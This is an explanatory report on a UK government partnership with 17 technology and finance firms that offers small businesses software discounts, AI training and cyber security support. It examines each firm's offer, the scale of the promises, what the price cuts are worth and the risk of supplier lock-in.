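# The UK government's partnership with 17 firms on AI and software discounts for small businesses

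## What did the government announce?

The SME Technology Adoption Accelerator is a partnership between the UK government and 17 technology and finance firms. It gives small businesses one place to find the firms' software discounts, free training and advice on using artificial intelligence (AI). The government launched it on Tuesday 1 December 2026 at the Backing Your Business Festival in London. The main official document is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses* (2026), a press release that also carries the names of two ministers, Jonathan Reynolds and Lord Leong. In it, the department promises training, discounts and hands-on support to "tens of thousands" of small businesses. The largest discount, 95% off Xero's accounting software, lasts six months.

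The accelerator launched in a week when ministers had good reason to address small firms. The festival took place in Westminster, four days before Small Business Saturday, an annual campaign that asks the public to spend money with small firms. *BT and Small Business Britain extend AI push as accelerator launches* (Young, 2026) describes the festival as part of a wider publicity campaign across government, also called Backing Your Business. On the same day, the chancellor, John Healey, received nearly 100 small business owners at 11 Downing Street (Ingham, 2026, *Chancellor John Healey hosts Small Business Saturday reception*).

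### The size of the promise

In the UK, a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) usually means any business with fewer than 250 employees, including sole traders, who run a business in their own name. Nearly all British businesses are SMEs. *UK business population falls by 104,000 as self-employed numbers drop* (Ingham, 2026) gives official estimates for the start of 2026 of about 5.5 million private firms with fewer than 50 staff, 39,220 with 50 to 249, and 8,355 with 250 or more. About 4.1 million of the firms in the smallest group are sole traders with no employees.

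The promise is modest compared with those numbers. "Tens of thousands" could mean anything from 20,000 firms, about 0.4% of the country's SMEs, to 99,999, or 1.8%. Both figures are smaller than the margin of error on the official count of businesses, which is plus or minus 109,000. Without sole traders who have no staff, 99,999 firms would still be only about 7% of the 1.5 million or so that remain. One could argue for excluding these sole traders because many run very simple businesses and may have little to gain from more software.

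It is also unclear how the department arrived at its phrase, because two of the offers on its list have larger targets. Visa's programme is meant for more than 157,000 businesses in the UK and Ireland over three years, and Mastercard aims to reach 1.4 million SMEs with online cyber security lessons. Reaching a firm could mean as little as one visit to a website, so the department may have counted only the firms it expects to receive something more substantial.

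Receiving support is also not the same as adoption, which means using a technology regularly in a business rather than just buying or trying it. If a café owner takes out a discounted accounting subscription in December but is back on a spreadsheet by March, the café would still count as a success under the department's promise, even though it hasn't adopted the software.

### A list of other people's offers

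The government's "accelerator" is essentially a list of the companies' offers, published on a campaign page for digital support on business.gov.uk, its website for businesses. The companies or their partner organisations supply the products and discounts. Xero's discount, for instance, has its own page on Xero's website. This differs from the usual business meaning of "accelerator", which is a programme that takes a group of young companies through several months of mentoring, often with some investment.

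Much of the list builds on the companies' existing work. eBay is extending an AI training programme through 2027, and Business Quarter's *Government launches SME technology adoption accelerator* (2026) notes that other participants are using their established customer support and training schemes. At least one offer was not available at launch. The payments company Square plans to open its offer in the first quarter of 2027, with full terms to follow.

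The list still has some use, because a small firm cannot take free training it has never heard of. Training providers seem to regard this as a real problem. The Small Business Commissioner's *I want the UK to be the most digitally capable* describes a meeting at which every company present already ran some form of training or support for its small business customers. They asked how government websites could direct firms to it, and the accelerator is a fairly direct answer to that question.

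The same website hosts the Business Growth Service, the government's single point of access to business support in the UK. Enterprise Nation, a small-business support organisation, describes the service in its newsletter as tailored guidance that helps firms find grants, advice and resources from across government. A firm that visits the site for discounted bookkeeping software might therefore also learn about export advice or a grant, which is presumably part of the government's aim.

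Enterprise Nation will help run Google's training events for the accelerator and will deliver Visa's programme. The department also relied on Enterprise Nation's research when it said that small firms could save up to three and a half weeks a year by using basic digital technology.

### Terms that nobody has published

As of 5 December 2026, there was no known budget for the accelerator, contract between the government and the 17 firms, process for choosing them, eligibility rule for the scheme as a whole, end date or evaluation plan.

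Some of these gaps are easy to explain. If the companies pay for their own discounts, the scheme may cost the taxpayer little more than a web page, a festival and some civil servants' time. The lack of a stated selection process is more awkward, because a place on a government website is worth something to a company that sells accounting software. Any competitor outside the 17 would have good reason to ask how the department chose the firms and whether the list is still open.

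Each company seems to set its own eligibility rules and end dates. Zoom's trial of its paid service is for businesses with up to 50 people. Intuit's discount on its QuickBooks software lasts 12 months, while Xero's lasts six.

The Law Society's *New funding for SMEs to receive training on AI technology* sets out the terms of an earlier government pilot for 2024–25, which had £6.4 million in grants for AI skills training. A firm had to operate in the UK, employ between 1 and 249 people, have traded for at least a year and pay half the cost of the training. Those rules excluded the 4.1 million sole traders who employ nobody. The accelerator's offers have looser rules, and some, such as Zoom's free basic plan, are specifically for sole traders.

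The most serious omission is probably an evaluation plan. The companies will know how many small businesses signed up, how many stayed and how many started paying the full price, but without a plan the public may never find out.

The department does plan to test something similar in a separate project. According to Business Quarter, the department is looking for a partner to run a one-year pilot of digital adoption support in the 2027/28 financial year. Applications close on 11 December 2026, and the department expects to decide on funding in early February. The pilot will have public money, and the department also wants contributions from industry, such as mentoring, training materials and the use of existing facilities. It will test whether coordinated public and private support can overcome the barriers to adoption, and the evidence could shape a later national programme. Launching the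 partnership before running the pilot is a little odd, but a list of discounts costs so little to publish that waiting for the results might not have made sense either.

In a January 2026 notice, the Department for Business and Trade (2026) listed a £316,981 consultancy contract on SMEs' digital adoption. The contract pays for a research trial and runs from November 2025 to May 2027. It has no visible connection with the 17 firms, though a reader could easily mistake it for the accelerator's contract.

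### The government's reasons

The department argues that the UK lags behind its international competitors in technology adoption, but does not quantify the gap. It says businesses give several reasons for not investing: they do not know where to look, they worry about cost and risk, and they lack skills and confidence with digital tools.

The accelerator fits this diagnosis reasonably well. A single page helps owners who don't know where to look, free training helps with skills, and the discounts help with cost for as long as they last. Risk is the hardest problem for a list of offers to address, because a cheaper subscription doesn't reassure an owner who is afraid of giving customer records to an AI tool.

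A week before the launch, *FSB warns small businesses losing out as confusing support system blocks access* (Evans, 2026) reported a complaint from the Federation of Small Businesses (FSB), a membership body that lobbies for small firms, that a confusing government support system was keeping businesses from the help available to them. A page that collects 17 companies' offers could simplify that system, but it could also add another page for businesses to find.

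The department says the package is particularly for small retail, hospitality and leisure businesses on the high street, though it does not appear to be restricted to them. One offer is clearly made for the sector, a free trial for hospitality firms of Planday, Xero's software for planning staff shifts. The emphasis also matches the government's other policies that autumn. In a statement that Ingham quotes in the report on business numbers, a government spokesperson pointed to a plan to take around 70,000 more retail, hospitality and leisure businesses out of business rates, the tax on commercial property. That tax relief is likely to matter much more to a struggling pub than cheap software.

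AI is more prominent in the press release's title than in the offers. The title refers to saving time and money "by adopting AI", while the text mostly refers to "digital tools and AI". The list includes half-price broadband, card payments and bookkeeping. A firm could take up several of these without knowingly using AI, which matters when interpreting any future claim about how many businesses the accelerator has helped to adopt AI.

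### The Cyber Action Toolkit

Alongside the companies' offers, the department pointed small firms to the Cyber Action Toolkit, a free tool from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency. The toolkit gives sole traders and small businesses personalised steps to protect themselves against common attacks. The department names phishing, where a fraudulent message tricks someone into giving away a password or a payment; the hacking of email accounts; and ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays. Another government page, Help to Grow's *Adopting digital technologies and software*, includes a similar NCSC tool, where a business answers a few simple questions and gets a list of things it can do straight away.

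The toolkit comes nearest of anything in the announcement to addressing the worry about risk. Young cites research in which 63% of UK small businesses named data privacy and security as their biggest concerns about using AI. BT commissioned the research with Small Business Britain, an organisation that supports small firms, and has a commercial interest in the result because it sells broadband with added security. Still, the finding matches what the department says it hears from businesses. The toolkit covers attacks by criminals outside the firm, but firms may also worry about what AI suppliers do with their data.

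The toolkit is meant to work with Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for firms with basic protections in place. The government had made the certificate cheaper a month earlier. DIGIT's *UK Gov Offers SMEs 75% Cyber Essentials Discount* (2026) reports that the package also included free expert guidance. EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026) adds that the discount applies to a firm's first certification, and that a separate grant of up to £7 million will help certain suppliers get certified. The government has given less detail about the accelerator's funding and who will receive it.

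### Reactions

Most of the early comment came from people involved in the scheme. Faisal (2026), in *UK Gives Small Firms Free AI Training and 95% Discounts*, reports praise from Lord Leong, the Minister for Small Business and Enterprise, and from Phil Smith, who called the support meaningful and practical. Smith chairs the SME Digital Adoption Taskforce, the industry-led group that had recommended such a partnership. BT and Small Business Britain responded by extending their own training partnership, which they say delivered more than 35 free online sessions in 2026.

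In their research, 48% of the small businesses also said they would be more likely to adopt AI or improve their cyber security if they saw other small businesses doing so successfully. The accelerator's design fits this result a little awkwardly, because it mainly presents them with a list of large companies.

No opposition party had publicly responded by 5 December, and the FSB had not publicly given a verdict on the accelerator itself. Press coverage mostly summarised the offers, with some sensible warnings to read the small print. Business Quarter told firms to check how long each offer lasts and who qualifies, particularly where a subscription returns to its standard price after an introductory period. Faisal gave a similar warning about free trials that lead to paid products, but thought the free training and steep discounts made it cheaper for a business that had never tried AI tools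 to find out whether they help.

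## What does each of the 17 firms offer?

Most of the 17 firms offer small businesses training or advice, and about a third also offer discounts. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade describes most of the offers in its announcement, and Business Quarter gives more detail about Zoom's.

Faisal names 16 of the companies. The seventeenth seems to be Sage, a Newcastle company that sells accounting and payroll software. Its offer appears in *Northern Ireland’s small businesses offered free AI training and discounts* (2026), a report by Love Ballymena, a local news site in County Antrim.

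Faisal's list of 16 participants includes Amazon Web Services, Cisco and IBM, but Faisal doesn't describe an offer from any of them. Amazon Web Services rents out computing power and storage, Cisco makes networking equipment, and IBM sells software and IT services. Cisco and IBM both run free online courses and may be contributing those, since that would be easy, but this is only a guess.

| Firm | Offer | Type | Limit | New or existing? |
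|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Barclays | AI learning, coaching, programmes and events through Eagle Labs | Training, advice | None stated | Existing network |
| BT | Half-price business broadband and AI Receptionist; digital skills training; AI and cyber security advice; cyber-attack exercises | Price cut, training, advice | Six months for AI Receptionist | Training extended; exercises due in 2027 |
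| Cisco | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Dell Technologies | Two workshops and an AI starter kit with Microsoft 365 | Training, free trial | 30 days for the trial | Not stated |
| eBay | ChatGPT Enterprise and practical training through AI Activate | Free access, training | Six more months of ChatGPT Enterprise | Extended through 2027 |
| Google | Career Certificates, Digital Garage training and AI events | Training | 5,000 certificate licences; four events | New events, existing courses |
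| IBM | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Intuit | 75% off QuickBooks, an onboarding session and the "More with AI" course | Price cut, training | 12 months for the discount; 15,000 businesses at first for the course | New course; similar QuickBooks discount elsewhere |
| Lloyds | AI and data apprenticeships, bootcamps, masterclasses and productivity clinics | Funded apprenticeship, training, advice | None stated | Not stated |
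| Mastercard | Online cyber security academy | Training | Aims to reach 1.4 million SMEs | New |
| Microsoft | AI coaching, security checks and 30-day plans | Advice | None stated | Not stated |
| Sage | 90% off accounting software, a toolkit, advice and training | Price cut, training, advice | 10 months for the discount | Lasts longer than similar discounts elsewhere |
| Square | Free payment processing, demos and e-learning | Price cut, training | 3 million in payments, shared by all eligible firms | Due in early 2027 |
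| Visa | "AI for Every Business" support programme | Training, advice | More than 157,000 firms over three years | Not stated |
| Xero | 95% off accounting software, onboarding, webinars and a Planday trial | Price cut, free trial, training | Six months for the discount | Slightly larger than a similar discount elsewhere |
| Zoom | Workplace Basic for sole traders; Workplace Pro trial, then a discount | Free plan, free trial, price cut | 30 days and 15 licences for the trial | Existing free plan |

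### Courses and apprenticeships

Google is offering 5,000 free licences for its Career Certificates, online courses that prepare people for jobs such as data analyst or IT support worker. The courses usually take months of part-time study. They would suit a firm that wants to train an employee for a new role, but would not be much help to an owner who needs help quickly with a task such as invoicing. There is no stated limit on how many licences one firm can have.

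An owner with less time could try Google Digital Garage, which offers free digital skills training and has no stated cap. Google is also adding four events focused on practical uses of AI to its AI Works for Small Business series, with the British Chambers of Commerce and Enterprise Nation as partners. The four events can't reach many people, though, since 200 owners at each would total only 800 nationwide.

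Intuit created a digital training module, "More with AI", for the accelerator. It is free, initially for 15,000 small businesses, and is separate from the 45-minute onboarding session that Intuit gives new QuickBooks customers. It isn't clear whether a business has to use QuickBooks to take the module. That requirement would make it much less useful to businesses that have already chosen Xero or Sage.

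Lloyds' offer requires the most from a business. Its AI Skills Programme includes fully funded apprenticeships in AI and data. An apprenticeship combines a job with formal training, usually over a year or more, and the apprentice can be a new recruit or an existing employee. "Fully funded" normally refers to the training, so the employer would still have to pay the apprentice and manage without them during study time.

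That could be a very good deal for a wholesaler with 60 staff and years of unanalysed sales records. A hairdresser with two employees would probably get more from the programme's shorter options, which are bootcamps (intensive courses), masterclasses and productivity clinics. The number of places on any of these is unknown.

### Coaching and workshops

Microsoft promises free AI coaching, security checks and a personalised 30-day plan for adopting AI. A plan made for one business could be more useful than a general course, because many owners don't know which of their tasks an AI tool could do. The "AI coaching" might come from a person or from an AI tool. Microsoft could provide an automated coach to far more businesses than human coaches would have time to advise.

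Dell, which sells computers, offers businesses a workshop, then a starter kit with a free 30-day trial of Microsoft 365, and later a follow-up workshop. The follow-up is sensible because people often discover what they don't understand only after using a product for a couple of weeks. Microsoft 365 is mostly office software, such as Word, Excel and email, with some AI features. A business that already pays for it would gain little from the trial but could still find the workshops useful.

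Barclays offers "learning, coaching, programmes and events" through Eagle Labs, its network for supporting start-ups and growing businesses. The stated aim is to help firms build understanding and confidence in AI and explore how they could use it. The description doesn't give details, so a business would have to contact Eagle Labs to find out what is available nearby.

BT combines free advice with products. Young reports that its support includes an AI Adoption and Cyber Hub, in addition to the online sessions it already runs with Small Business Britain. BT will also hold free events in 2027 where businesses can practise responding to a simulated cyber-attack. This is one of the more unusual offers, since a small firm may have a ransomware policy but has probably never rehearsed its response to an attack.

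### The two largest programmes

Visa's "AI for Every Business" is a three-year programme of free help with adopting AI "effectively and securely", but it is unclear how much help each business will receive. Enterprise Nation delivers it with support from the Visa Foundation, the card company's charitable arm. It is for micro businesses (fewer than 10 employees) and small businesses (fewer than 50), so medium-sized firms appear to be excluded.

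Visa's target of more than 157,000 businesses works out at about 52,000 a year. Enterprise Nation has some experience at this scale. Its *One in five small businesses regularly use AI* reports that nearly 90,000 people have used the organisation's free Tech Hub, a website where owners answer a few short questions and get a plan, along with guides, webinars and expert support. Visa's target is ambitious but plausible if a similar website provides much of the support. It would be far harder to meet if each business received several hours with an adviser.

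Mastercard's new free platform, "Mastercard SME Academy: Cybersecurity", offers education, guidance and practical resources. Mastercard aims to reach 1.4 million UK SMEs with it, about a quarter of the total.

### Trying the tools

eBay's AI Activate is the offer that most directly gives small firms an AI tool to work with. The programme combines practical training with free access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for organisations. eBay is extending it throughout 2027, with an additional six months of free access for participants and dedicated sessions at events around the country. A seller could use ChatGPT to draft product descriptions, answer customers' questions or compare prices, and six months should be long enough to see whether it saves any time.

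The word "additional" suggests that existing participants will get six more months, but it could also mean a new round of free access for sellers who join in 2027. The programme is probably of little use to businesses that don't sell on eBay, if they can join at all.

Zoom offers sole traders Workplace Basic, its free video meeting service. Businesses with up to 50 people can try the paid version, Workplace Pro, for 30 days on up to 15 licences, and then get a discount of unstated size. A firm with 40 office staff would therefore have to choose who takes part. The service includes AI-written meeting summaries and notes, which anyone who attended the meeting can easily check for mistakes.

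### How much of the package is AI?

By a rough count, 10 of the 14 firms whose offers are known include something explicitly about AI. Six of them, Barclays, Dell, eBay, Lloyds, Microsoft and Visa, focus on AI, while BT, Google, Intuit and Zoom combine it with other things. The other four, Mastercard, Sage, Square and Xero, mainly offer cyber security training, accounting software or payment processing.

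Only two of the known offers include a product whose main purpose is to provide AI. eBay's offer includes ChatGPT Enterprise, and BT's includes AI Receptionist, a virtual assistant that answers customers' calls at any hour. Barclays, Lloyds, Microsoft and Visa teach or advise firms about AI, but a business that completes their programmes may still have to choose a tool and pay for it.

Some of the other firms offer AI as a feature of software that a small business would probably buy for another reason. Intuit describes QuickBooks as AI-powered, and Zoom writes meeting notes. Sage's accounting software also has an AI assistant, although Love Ballymena's description of the offer does not mention it. According to Enterprise Nation's *Sage Accounting*, a page for another Sage discount, the assistant drafts payment reminders in the owner's tone, categorises payments and matches them with the business's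 records. For an owner who hates chasing late payers, this could be more useful than a general chatbot.

The rest of the package is fairly ordinary business technology, such as Planday's rota software and Microsoft 365. BT also lists BTnet, an internet connection that a business does not share with other customers, but states no discount for it. Any business could presumably buy BTnet anyway, so it is hard to see why it is on the list.

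The largest discounts are also for products that small firms were buying long before the AI boom. This may be sensible, because a business that keeps its records on paper would have to get them onto a computer before an AI tool could do much with them.

### What is new?

The clearest new offers are Mastercard's academy, Intuit's "More with AI" course and Google's four events, although the events belong to an existing series. Square's free processing is also a new pledge, but it has not started. eBay and BT are extending existing programmes. The department does not describe the offers from Dell, Lloyds, Microsoft or Visa as new. They may already have been running, or the department may have just left the word out.

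Small businesses can find similar accounting discounts outside the accelerator. *Best Offers for Making Tax Digital accounting software*, a price comparison for firms that need software to send their tax records to the government, lists 90% off Xero and QuickBooks for six months and 90% off Sage for three. Xero's accelerator discount is only five percentage points better than its listed one. Intuit's accelerator discount is smaller than the one listed for QuickBooks but lasts twice as long.

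Sage offers the same percentage discount in the accelerator, but for 10 months instead of three. Capital on Tap, a business credit card company, has arranged a similar deal for its own customers, who get 90% off Sage for six months if they are new to the software. If the accelerator's discounts have a similar rule, firms that already use the software will get nothing from them.

Some businesses could get a bigger discount than the accelerator's largest. From 14 July 2026 to 31 March 2027, Lloyds Bank customers who open a qualifying business account and meet Xero's conditions can get six months of Xero free. They may also receive a £200 Amazon gift card. New customers who switch from another bank can qualify, as can existing customers who open an account for a new business. Lloyds and Xero are both in the accelerator, but the department's list does not include this joint offer under either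 name.

Several of the firms had also worked together on training before the launch. Google, Sage, Dell and Square helped Enterprise Nation build the Tech Hub. In June 2026, Sage started a partnership with Google and Multiverse, a training company, to teach practical AI skills to small businesses in the North East of England (Prolific North, *Newcastle's Sage launches small business AI partnership with Google and Multiverse*, 2026). A business owner in Newcastle may therefore have already seen three or four of these offers under different names.

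### Why the capacities don't add up

Four of the programmes come with large numbers: Google's 5,000 licences, Intuit's 15,000 businesses, Visa's 157,000 and Mastercard's 1.4 million. Their sum, 1,577,000, is not a meaningful total.

The main problem is double counting. If a florist in Leeds took Intuit's course, joined Visa's programme and signed up for Mastercard's academy, the total would include the same shop three times. This is quite likely to happen because the accelerator puts all the offers on one page, and an owner keen enough to take one free course is more likely than most to take another.

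The numbers also measure different things. Google counts licences, and a firm uses one for each employee it trains, while Intuit and Visa count businesses. Visa's total covers the UK and Ireland over three years, with no published split between the two countries. Intuit's number is an initial limit that the company may raise, and Mastercard's is an aim with no stated deadline.

The programmes also differ in how much help they give a business. A Career Certificate could take an employee several months, while Mastercard might count a firm after a few minutes on its website. Mastercard accounts for 89% of the combined figure, so the total mostly counts the audience for cyber security lessons and is a poor measure of AI support.

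Intuit's 15,000 places would cover less than 0.3% of the UK's SMEs, and Google's licences would cover less than 0.1% even if no business took more than one. Most of the other firms have not published how many places or licences they offer. The number of different businesses that completed something would be a better measure, but the companies would have to share and match their customer records to work it out. They may be reluctant, especially the three that sell competing accounting software.

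### What could a café use?

A café with five staff might use a paper rota and a card machine, and keep its accounts on a spreadsheet. As a high-street hospitality business, it is close to the kind of firm the department has in mind.

The owner could start with accounting software, choosing between Xero, QuickBooks and Sage. The café needs only one of them, and the best choice depends on the price after the discount ends and which one the café's accountant prefers. If the owner was already thinking of moving the business account to Lloyds, Xero could be free for six months.

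As a hospitality firm, the café can also get Xero's free trial of Planday. The software could help if shifts change every week, but with five staff a paper rota may work just as well. BT's half-price broadband could save the café money once its current contract allows it to switch. The AI Receptionist might be worth trying if customers often ring to book a table during the lunch rush, when nobody is free to answer.

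The owner could ask Microsoft for a 30-day plan and take Intuit's course while places last, which would probably be enough advice for one winter. The café is also small enough for Visa's programme, although the department gives no start date for its support. Zoom's trial would cover all five employees, but they see each other every morning and have little need for video meetings. eBay's programme would make sense only if the café sold something on eBay, such as its own coffee beans.

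An apprenticeship through Lloyds would be hard for the business to manage, since one apprentice would make up a fifth of its staff. The owner could send someone to a masterclass instead.

Other offers will not start until 2027. BT has not yet held its cyber-attack exercises, and Google has not published dates or locations for its four events, so the nearest one could be far away. Square plans to open its free processing between January and March, and only for eligible businesses that start using both Square Payments and a Square Card. If the café's card machine contract runs out in December, the owner will have to decide whether to sign a new one then or wait for Square's offer, whose full terms Square has not yet published.

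## What are the price cuts worth, and what happens when they end?

Xero offers the largest percentage discount in the accelerator, at 95%, but Intuit's 75% off QuickBooks saves a firm considerably more because it lasts a year instead of six months.

If P is the monthly list price, a new Xero customer pays 5% of P for six months (0.3P in total) and full price for the rest of the year (6P). That is 6.3P instead of 12P, a saving of 47.5%. A QuickBooks customer pays a quarter of P for 12 months, or 3P, and saves 75%. A Sage customer gets 90% off for 10 months, paying P over that period and 2P over the last two months, so the total is also 3P.

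The longer a firm keeps the software, the smaller the discount is as a share of the total cost. At a monthly list price of P, three years cost 36P. Xero's discount takes 5.7P off that, about 16%, while Intuit's and Sage's each take off 9P, or 25%.

### The savings in pounds

Xero's *Plans built for you to grow* lists four main plans, from £18 to £70 a month. Harris's *How much does QuickBooks cost?* lists five QuickBooks plans, from £10 to £128 a month. These prices exclude VAT, which adds 20% for a business that can't reclaim it.

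| Plan | List price per month | First year at list price | First year with the accelerator | Three years with the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xero Ignite | £18 | £216 | £113.40 | £545.40 |
| Xero Grow | £39 | £468 | £245.70 | £1,181.70 |
| Xero Comprehensive | £55 | £660 | £346.50 | £1,666.50 |
| Xero Ultimate | £70 | £840 | £441 | £2,121 |
| QuickBooks Sole Trader Plus | £10 | £120 | £30 | £270 |
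| QuickBooks Simple Start | £18 | £216 | £54 | £486 |
| QuickBooks Essentials | £40 | £480 | £120 | £1,080 |
| QuickBooks Plus | £60 | £720 | £180 | £1,620 |
| QuickBooks Advanced | £128 | £1,536 | £384 | £3,456 |

Xero's ordinary discount covers only the basic subscription, so extras such as payroll for additional staff stay at full price. The accelerator's discount may well work the same way, in which case businesses that buy extras would save a smaller percentage of their total bill than the discount rate.

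A café with five people on its payroll would probably need Xero's Grow plan, since Ignite allows only 10 supplier bills a month. Grow includes payroll for one person, and the other four cost £1.50 each a month. The café would pay £7.95 a month for six months and £45 a month after that, for a total of £317.70 over the first year.

The nearest QuickBooks plan is Essentials, because the cheaper Simple Start can't record unpaid bills. According to Harris's figures, payroll for five people adds £11.50 a month. With Intuit's discount applied only to the subscription, the café would pay £258 in the first year, about £60 less than with Xero. After that, QuickBooks would cost £51.50 a month against Xero's £45, and by the end of the third year QuickBooks would have cost about £96 more in total.

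### BT and Square

BT is offering its AI Receptionist at half price for six months, which saves the equivalent of three full monthly payments. This is 25% of the first year's cost and about 8% of the cost over three years.

The saving in pounds depends on how long a firm's customers spend on the phone. BT's *AI Receptionist* lists bundles of 100 to 14,000 minutes a month, with a charge for each extra minute. The smallest bundle would cover 50 two-minute calls a month, or fewer than two a day. As a rough guide, Fasthosts' *AI Receptionist UK* advertises a similar service from £39 a month. At that price, BT's discount would save £117 in the first year. Fasthosts puts the usual range for entry-level services at £30 to £100 a month, which would make the saving £90 to £300.

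BT's half-price broadband could be worth more, but the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade does not say how long the price lasts. If it lasted for a full two-year contract, a small business would save the cost of a year's broadband at full price.

Square pledges free processing on up to "3m" of gross payment volume, the total value of the card payments that customers make. The pledge is worth only the fees Square waives on those payments, which are a small percentage of 3m. The department gives neither a currency nor a fee rate. If the figure is in pounds and the fee is, for illustration, 1.75%, the whole pledge is worth £52,500.

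All the eligible businesses share that sum. A café that takes £3,000 a week by card takes £156,000 a year, so 19 such cafés would use up the pledge in about a year and save £2,730 each. If 10,000 businesses shared it equally, each would save £5.25.

### How much of the discount is extra?

Xero was still offering its 90% discount a week before the launch. The accelerator saves a further 0.3P, which is £5.40 on the cheapest plan in the table and £21 on the most expensive. Businesses could therefore get about 95% of the accelerator's saving on Xero without it.

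The 90% offer was not unusual either. Xero's *Terms & Conditions* for an earlier promotion set the same discount for six months, with a maximum saving of £318.60.

Intuit's discount is harder to judge. It saves customers more than the usual 90% off QuickBooks for six months, with a difference of £144 over a year on the Essentials plan. But on 3 December, two days after the launch, the QuickBooks pricing page advertised a "Black Friday offer" of 90% off for a full year. Essentials would cost £48 for the year under that deal and £120 under the accelerator.

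The Black Friday offer may have had less convenient terms, since a 2024 version of the 12-month discount required QuickBooks customers to pay for the whole year upfront. QuickBooks' *Accounting software for new businesses* advertised 90% off for only six months that same week, so the best price seems to have depended on which page a customer opened. Once the Black Friday offer ends, the accelerator could easily be the better deal again.

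| Deal | First year of Xero Grow | First year of QuickBooks Essentials |
|---|---|---|
| List price | £468 | £480 |
| 90% off for six months | £257.40 | £264 |
| The accelerator | £245.70 | £120 |
| Six months free through a bank | £234 | – |
| 90% off for 12 months | – | £48 |

The onboarding session in Intuit's offer is nothing extra. A week before the launch, QuickBooks was already giving every new customer one.

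Several banks offer a better price on Xero. Santander's *Xero accounting software* describes six free months for new Xero customers. Lloyds offers the same, and Revolut has a similar deal on Xero's cheaper plans for its Pro account holders. Lloyds also sends a gift card after the customer's first full-price payment, so someone who chose the Grow plan would pay £234 in the first year and get £200 back as shopping credit.

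Lloyds Bank's offer excludes businesses with a turnover above £3 million and anyone who has tried Xero before. To get the gift card, the customer must also connect the new bank account to Xero within seven months. Opening a business account is more work than clicking on a discount, but for a new firm that needs an account anyway, the bank's deal is better than the accelerator's.

Lloyds Bank's *3 Business Account offers worth up to £1,000* combined the free Xero plan with £200 in cash and two years without an account fee. Applications closed on 30 November, the day before the government launched the accelerator.

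### When the discount ends

Xero's subscriptions renew every month until the customer cancels, and Lloyds warns that Xero requires a month's notice. An owner who signs up on 10 December would start paying full price around 10 June, and would need to give notice by about 10 May to avoid it. An owner on the Grow plan who gave notice a month late would pay £39, more than three times the £11.70 they had paid in total for the previous six months.

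QuickBooks is easier to leave because it has no contract and customers can cancel at any time without a fee. When a discount expires, QuickBooks charges the list price at that date, which may be higher than when the customer signed up.

Harris notes that customers who choose QuickBooks' 30-day free trial can't then get the 90% discount. It isn't clear whether the accelerator's discounts have a similar rule, so an owner should check before starting a free trial of either product.

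List prices have been rising quickly. The accountancy firm UHY reported that Xero would raise the price of its Grow plan from £33 to £37 in September 2025, and the plan now costs £39. QuickBooks Essentials cost £24 a month until December 2023 and costs £40 today, an increase of two thirds in three years. In a post on QuickBooks' user forum, AG777 (2025) complained that a charity's monthly bill would reach £56 in January 2026, up from £32 in 2022, and that part of the increase was for "some AI stuff that always gets it wrong". The company replied by linking the increases to improvements in the product.

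Full-price customers face the same increases, so the increases don't cancel out the discount, but the three-year costs above look too low. If Grow went up by another £6 a month after the first year, the café would pay £144 more over the following two years, about two thirds of what it had saved through the accelerator.

### Why suppliers charge so little at first

Suppliers pay to win customers, whether through advertising, sales staff or discounts. A discount has the advantage of costing the supplier very little when the customer would not otherwise have bought the software, because one more account on an existing online service is cheap to run.

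Suppose 10 firms take Xero's Grow plan through the accelerator, and seven leave when the discount ends. Xero would earn £117 from all 10 in the first six months. If the other three stayed for another 30 months, they would pay £3,510 between them. Support and other costs would reduce the profit, but Xero could still do well from the deal even though most of the firms left.

Suppliers also benefit from lock-in, the difficulty or cost of leaving once a firm's data and routines depend on a product. After six months, an accounting system holds the firm's invoices, supplier bills and bank transactions. The staff know where everything is, and the accountant has access. Moving to another system takes time, and it is easy to make mistakes.

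Even a modest switching cost can keep a customer for years. Suppose a rival product is £5 a month cheaper, but moving to it takes the owner 10 hours. If the owner's time is worth £20 an hour, the move costs £200, which takes 40 months to recover. Most owners would sensibly stay, so the first supplier can charge a bit more than its rival without losing them.

Competition limits this, because each supplier wants to make it easy for its rivals' customers to switch. QuickBooks, for example, offers new customers help moving their historical data from other software. A firm that wants to leave QuickBooks has to rely on its next supplier for that help.

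Fear of lock-in may also stop firms from adopting software at all. The SME Digital Adoption Taskforce (2025), whose members included people from Xero, Intuit and Sage, described small firms' concerns about lock-in, unclear switching costs and complicated processes in its final report. It suggested that the government seek advice on making software that needs a lot of a firm's data more transparent and standardised, and on making it easier to move that data to another supplier.

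The taskforce left data portability out of its 10 main recommendations, saying it had too little time to investigate. That is a pity, because a rule on portability might reassure a cautious owner more than an extra five percentage points off the price. The accelerator's published offers don't promise it. Before signing up, a firm can partly protect itself by asking what data it can export, in what format, and whether it can still read its old records after cancelling.

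### Making Tax Digital

Many small businesses now need accounting software because of Making Tax Digital, a programme from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority. It requires businesses to keep digital records and send in their figures through compatible software. VAT-registered businesses already have to do this for VAT.

The rules for income tax started on 6 April 2026 for sole traders and landlords with more than £50,000 a year from self-employment and property, before expenses. The threshold is due to fall to £30,000 in April 2027 and £20,000 in April 2028, under the timetable the government set out in 2025. People above the threshold must send HMRC an update every quarter and finalise their tax after the end of the year.

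Suppliers have used these deadlines to sell software. In summer 2026, Xero's *Get MTD for Income Tax ready* offered 80% off for six months, plus a £25 voucher for customers who used Xero to send their first quarterly update by 7 August.

A plumber who takes in £40,000 a year would come under the rules in April 2027 and would need compatible software by then, with or without the accelerator. The discount is therefore more likely to affect which supplier the plumber chooses than whether the plumber goes digital. Any later count of firms that signed up through the accelerator would include people who had to go digital anyway.

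The length of the discount also matters to the plumber. A Xero account opened on 10 December would reach full price in June, two months before the first quarterly update is due. Intuit's discount would last until the following December and cover the first two updates. Its Sole Trader Plus plan, which handles these updates but not VAT, would cost £30 for that year.

### The case for a cheap trial

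For a business with no such deadline, a steep discount makes it cheaper to find out whether the software helps. Suppose an owner thinks Xero's Grow plan has a one in four chance of being useful. Six months cost £234 at list price, so trying it makes sense only if success would be worth more than £936. At the accelerator's price of £11.70, success would need to be worth more than £46.80.

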